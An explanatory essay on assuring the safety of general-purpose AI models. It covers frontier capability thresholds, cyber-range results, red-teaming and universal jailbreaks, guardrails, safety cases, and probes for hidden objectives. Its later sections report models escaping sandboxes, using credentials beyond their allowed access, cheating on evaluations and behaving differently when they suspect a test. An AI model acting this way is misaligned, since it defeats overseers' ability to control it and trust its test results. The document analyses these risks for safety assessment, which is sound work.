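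The engineers should decide before release which results will reopen the case. If a fleet makes 5,000 approaches a month, a system exactly at its target would miss one sign a month on average, and four or more in fewer than 2% of months. Four misses in a month should therefore trigger a full review. A single miss should reopen the claim about missed signs at once if its cause could recur. Crews won't always notice that an alert failed to sound, so the airline can count misses by comparing each aircraft's recorded position with a map of the airport's signs. The case should also name someone with the authority to switch the system off during an investigation.

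## General-purpose models and agents

Engineers can list what might go wrong with a sign detector because it has one job. A single general-purpose language model may draft letters for one customer, answer another's chemistry questions, and spend hours running commands on a third's computers as an agent. Its developer can't list the hazards of every use because customers invent most of the uses after release. Khlaaf's advice to assess each use separately still suits a bank that builds a loan adviser on such a model, but it comes too late for the developer, who has to decide whether to release the model.

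Braband and Schäbe would set a safety integrity level (SIL) from a system's function, regardless of its internal workings. Nobody knows the function of a general-purpose model, so its developer has to start from the model itself. The leading developers therefore set risk levels by dangerous capability. They assess how much harm the model could do, or help somebody do, if nothing restrained it, and choose safeguards accordingly.

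### The three companies' thresholds

OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is at the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at the Critical level if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

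Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower, "tracked" levels, one of which covers models that might evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google runs early-warning evaluations before a new frontier model's first release. Each critical level has an alert threshold that prompts a closer look before a model reaches that level.

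Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. It also has a threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it helps compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Company | Levels | What reaching them triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards during development as well |
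| Google | Tracked | An assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Google | Critical | The same assessment with a safety case, and recommended security levels for the model's weights |
| Anthropic | Separate thresholds for weapons and AI research | An account of the risk and the safeguards in Anthropic's risk reports |

(A model's weights are the numbers that training produced. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.)

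Anthropic's entry is the least specific because the company changed its approach in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company has since dropped that unilateral commitment, although it notes that it can still choose to pause (Anthropic, 2026). Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines recommendations for the whole industry with a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports.

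The companies also differ on when the safeguards must start. OpenAI requires them during development at the Critical level. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before outside release. It requires those for its AI research levels before outside release and also before high-risk internal use. It doesn't require either kind before further development. OpenAI's rule seems better for cyber capabilities, because a model that can attack computers can do so while its developers are still testing it.

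Google may also accept a release more readily if another company already offers a similar model with weak safeguards, since the release then adds little risk. By contrast, an assessor would not lower the SIL required of a robot guard because a neighbouring factory's guard had a lower one. Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

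None of these thresholds specifies a failure rate, as the SILs do. Words such as "severe" leave much to the judgement of the company, which also wants to release the model. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore decided to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

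Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework.

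### A rating and a test

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by isolating the test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, protecting its weights more strongly and adding monitoring. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules, and a significant number of these jobs were still paused when OpenAI gave an update later that month.

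OpenAI did all this on the basis of a preliminary assessment. It was right not to wait for proof of a dangerous capability, because the first proof may be an accident. Similarly, an engineer with a borderline exposure estimate should keep the stricter ASIL.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided outside evidence by publishing the results of a test called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building a simulated company network with modern protections. In earlier tests AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find, but it didn't in this one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), each model got a computer with access to the network but no login details, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research section.

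GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

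The result is relevant to the second definition of Critical, which covers new attacks on hardened targets, because the models had only a goal and devised and tested their own techniques. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, AISI considered this behaviour to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

A critic of the rating could question whether the attack was complete and whether the target was hardened. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so the test skipped a step that real attackers have to take. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, for technical reasons, and disabled the models' own safeguards.

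These are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any well-run company, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against, but they are weaker reasons to lower the rating. The disabled safeguards don't affect the rating, because a capability level describes the model without safeguards. AISI also regards the result as a minimum, since the models might have got further with a larger budget or a human guide. The test provides almost no evidence about the first definition, which concerns flaws in many real-world systems.

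### Scores that depend on the test

Twelve successes out of 12 support a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, but only on this network. They are repeated attempts at a single target, much like a dozen photographs of one road sign. Other tests of GPT-6 Astra gave very different figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

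| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On other scenarios from the same company, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%. A reader would think the model nearly unstoppable from the Zero Energy result alone, and might think it harmless from the Elite row alone. The model also did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges were for it.

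Attackers can often try again, which makes a low success rate more dangerous than it looks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's previous simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating models in testing as one of those elements, but such testing is expensive. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing time changes its measured capability and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A failed test at one limit is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Scores can also be too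 high, and AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Novices in a laboratory

A high score may also be a poor guide to what people can do with the model. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues compared AI models with expert virologists on written questions about practical laboratory problems. The best model answered 44% correctly, while the experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. This result may not mean that a novice with such a model could do much of an expert's laboratory work.

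Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

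A written test can't measure whether somebody has steady hands, notices a contaminated sample or knows which question to ask. When a threshold concerns whether a model helps novices, a trial with novices measures something much closer to the harm than any benchmark does.

The trial doesn't show that AI help was useless, however, because so few people finished that it couldn't exclude a doubling of the completion rate, from about 7% to 13%. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A company could reasonably use the result to argue that those models gave novices no dramatic advantage, but not to argue that a 2026 model falls below a threshold.

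### Red-teaming and guardrails

Capability tests usually run with the safeguards off, while red-teaming tests the safeguards. If a red team gets past them, it has found a gap that the developers can often close.

As with attacks on image classifiers, a failed attempt shows much less than a successful one. The bounds on rare failures in earlier sections assume that test cases resemble ordinary use, but an attacker searches for an input that works and can then share it. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to find universal jailbreaks, even in the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Even if a safeguard had been blocking 99.9% of harmful requests, it could block almost none from someone with a universal jailbreak.

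Many of the safeguards are guardrail classifiers, separate models that examine a request, an answer or a planned action and flag or block it if it looks dangerous. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic described using one set of classifiers to check text as the model produces it and another to look for threats afterwards. A model that is cheap to run would scan everything, and a stronger one would examine whatever seemed suspicious.

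Agents are harder to guard because they take so many actions. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a task takes 500 actions. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous action is 39%. A guardrail with a recall of 0.9 would reduce that to about 5%. But with a specificity of 0.99, it would also interrupt a harmless task five times on average, and a user who has already allowed several harmless actions will probably allow the next flagged action too.

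In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a more ambitious guardrail, a language model that predicts the consequences of an agent's planned actions. They tested four agents on office-style digital work and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, then with predictions as advice, and finally with a veto that sent risky actions back for revision. The table gives a score out of 100 for following safety rules in the digital work, and the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

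| Agent | Digital work, no prediction | Digital work, veto | Household tasks, no prediction | Household tasks, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The veto helped every agent with the digital work but only one with the household tasks. It also lowered GLM's completion score on the digital work from 85.7 to 77.3 and made the agents process about six times as much text per task. Predictions given only as advice made two of the four agents less safe in the digital work.

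The researchers then tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recorded tasks. As with rare signs, accuracy was often fairly high even when the predictor missed many risky actions. The predictions also became less reliable further into the future, where this kind of guardrail would be most useful.

More accurate predictions might not have made the agents safe either. When the researchers corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, perhaps because any warning makes an agent reconsider. When they checked predictions in a sandbox first, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. The guardrail's recall alone therefore doesn't show how safely the agent behaves. The veto is still worth trying, given the results on digital work, but the developer has to test the whole agent with the guardrail in place.

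### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases for its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's argument for safety changes between training and deployment. During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. Once customers use a model on their own files and accounts, containment offers less protection, so the argument depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

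Dividing the case into stages partly makes up for the missing function, because each stage gives the case a particular setting by determining who can use the model, which tools it has and what it could damage. Engineers can then test a claim such as "no model in training reaches the live internet". The claim for a public release is still far broader than any claim in the sign detector's case.

OpenAI also has evidence that gradual release catches problems that evaluations miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that a limited group of staff tried out. The model had passed the existing evaluations, but it failed in ways they had not captured. OpenAI withdrew it, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

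The case is weakest where its layers could fail together. In July 2026 OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now also monitors models, partly by reading their written reasoning. But a model capable enough to find an unknown hole in its sandbox may also act in ways that a monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, overseen by a board committee. That review would not be independent enough for a car's brakes, and models at the Critical level could do more damage than a car.

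### When a model suspects a test

In one test of conduct, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Neither figure is a failure rate in actual use, because most real tasks don't offer such an opportunity. If one task in 10,000 did, a million tasks would include 100 opportunities, and at the measured rate Mythos 5.2 would take about three of them.

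But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate is an average of two different rates:

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not),

where s is the share of scenarios in which it is suspicious. Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 0.9 and the model never misbehaves when suspicious. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% when it isn't. If suspicion makes no difference, both rates are 3.1%. The single figure fits either case, and running more scenarios of the same kind would only measure the average more precisely.

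A general-purpose model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a taxiway sign detector can't do. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the difference. Developers of AI models can likewise compare test results with records of real use, although a rare and well-hidden failure may not appear in those records either.

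### Tests of behaviour and evidence from inside

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent. A model that conceals an objective throughout its evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

In terms of probability, a test changes an assessor's mind only if the two models would tend to give different results. Suppose that the assessor starts with a 5% suspicion of a hidden objective. If the model would conceal it perfectly, the suspicion is still 5% after a million clean tests. If it would give itself away in one test in 100, independently each time, then 300 clean tests reduce the suspicion to

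0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰ / (0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%.

The argument is therefore conclusive only if the model's concealment is perfect. Behavioural tests can still help detect a model that sometimes slips, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a capable model would. Since models are getting better at recognising tests, it would be unwise to assume that they slip often enough for tests to catch them.

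Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for properties of moderate consequence that testers can break into specific parts, such as demographic bias or robustness to named disturbances, and that safety cases built on these tests are legitimate. Most of the systems in earlier sections fall into this group. Seth and Sankarapu object to laws and policies that call for assurance against hidden objectives or loss of control but accept behavioural tests as the evidence. They examined seven such instruments closely, including the EU's AI Act, and found none whose claims outside testers could fully check with the access they have.

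Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's internals. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies the activity of each of the model's neurons by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score separates, say, honest answers from deceptive ones. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. In another, a probe showed a model's tendency to refuse a request dropping sharply partway through its reasoning, before any sign of this appeared in the answer.

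In one contest, teams looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than the one without. But that team also had no access to the training data, so the tools may explain only part of the difference.

Probes have the weaknesses of any other classifier. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones, and a probe with those error rates would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probe was also trained on examples of deception that researchers could produce, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model. A probe that flags nothing therefore doesn't prove that a hidden objective is absent, and neither does a clean behavioural test, but using both helps because they could fail for different reasons.

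More ambitious methods, which try to identify the individual concepts a network uses, have often done worse than simple probes. Individual concepts are hard to isolate partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may help represent many of them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that none of these methods is mature enough to close the gap. As a modest first step, they ask companies that already give outside testers early access to their models to also let them run probes and compare a model's internals before and after training.

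That seems worth doing even if the probes are mediocre, because outside testers can currently seldom find out. In the meantime, a developer can make the narrower claim that the model's sandbox and monitors would stop it from doing serious harm even if it had a hidden objective. Engineers can test that claim by attacking the sandbox, which is a much better-defined task than searching for a hidden objective. The claim becomes harder to defend as the model itself gets better at attacking sandboxes.
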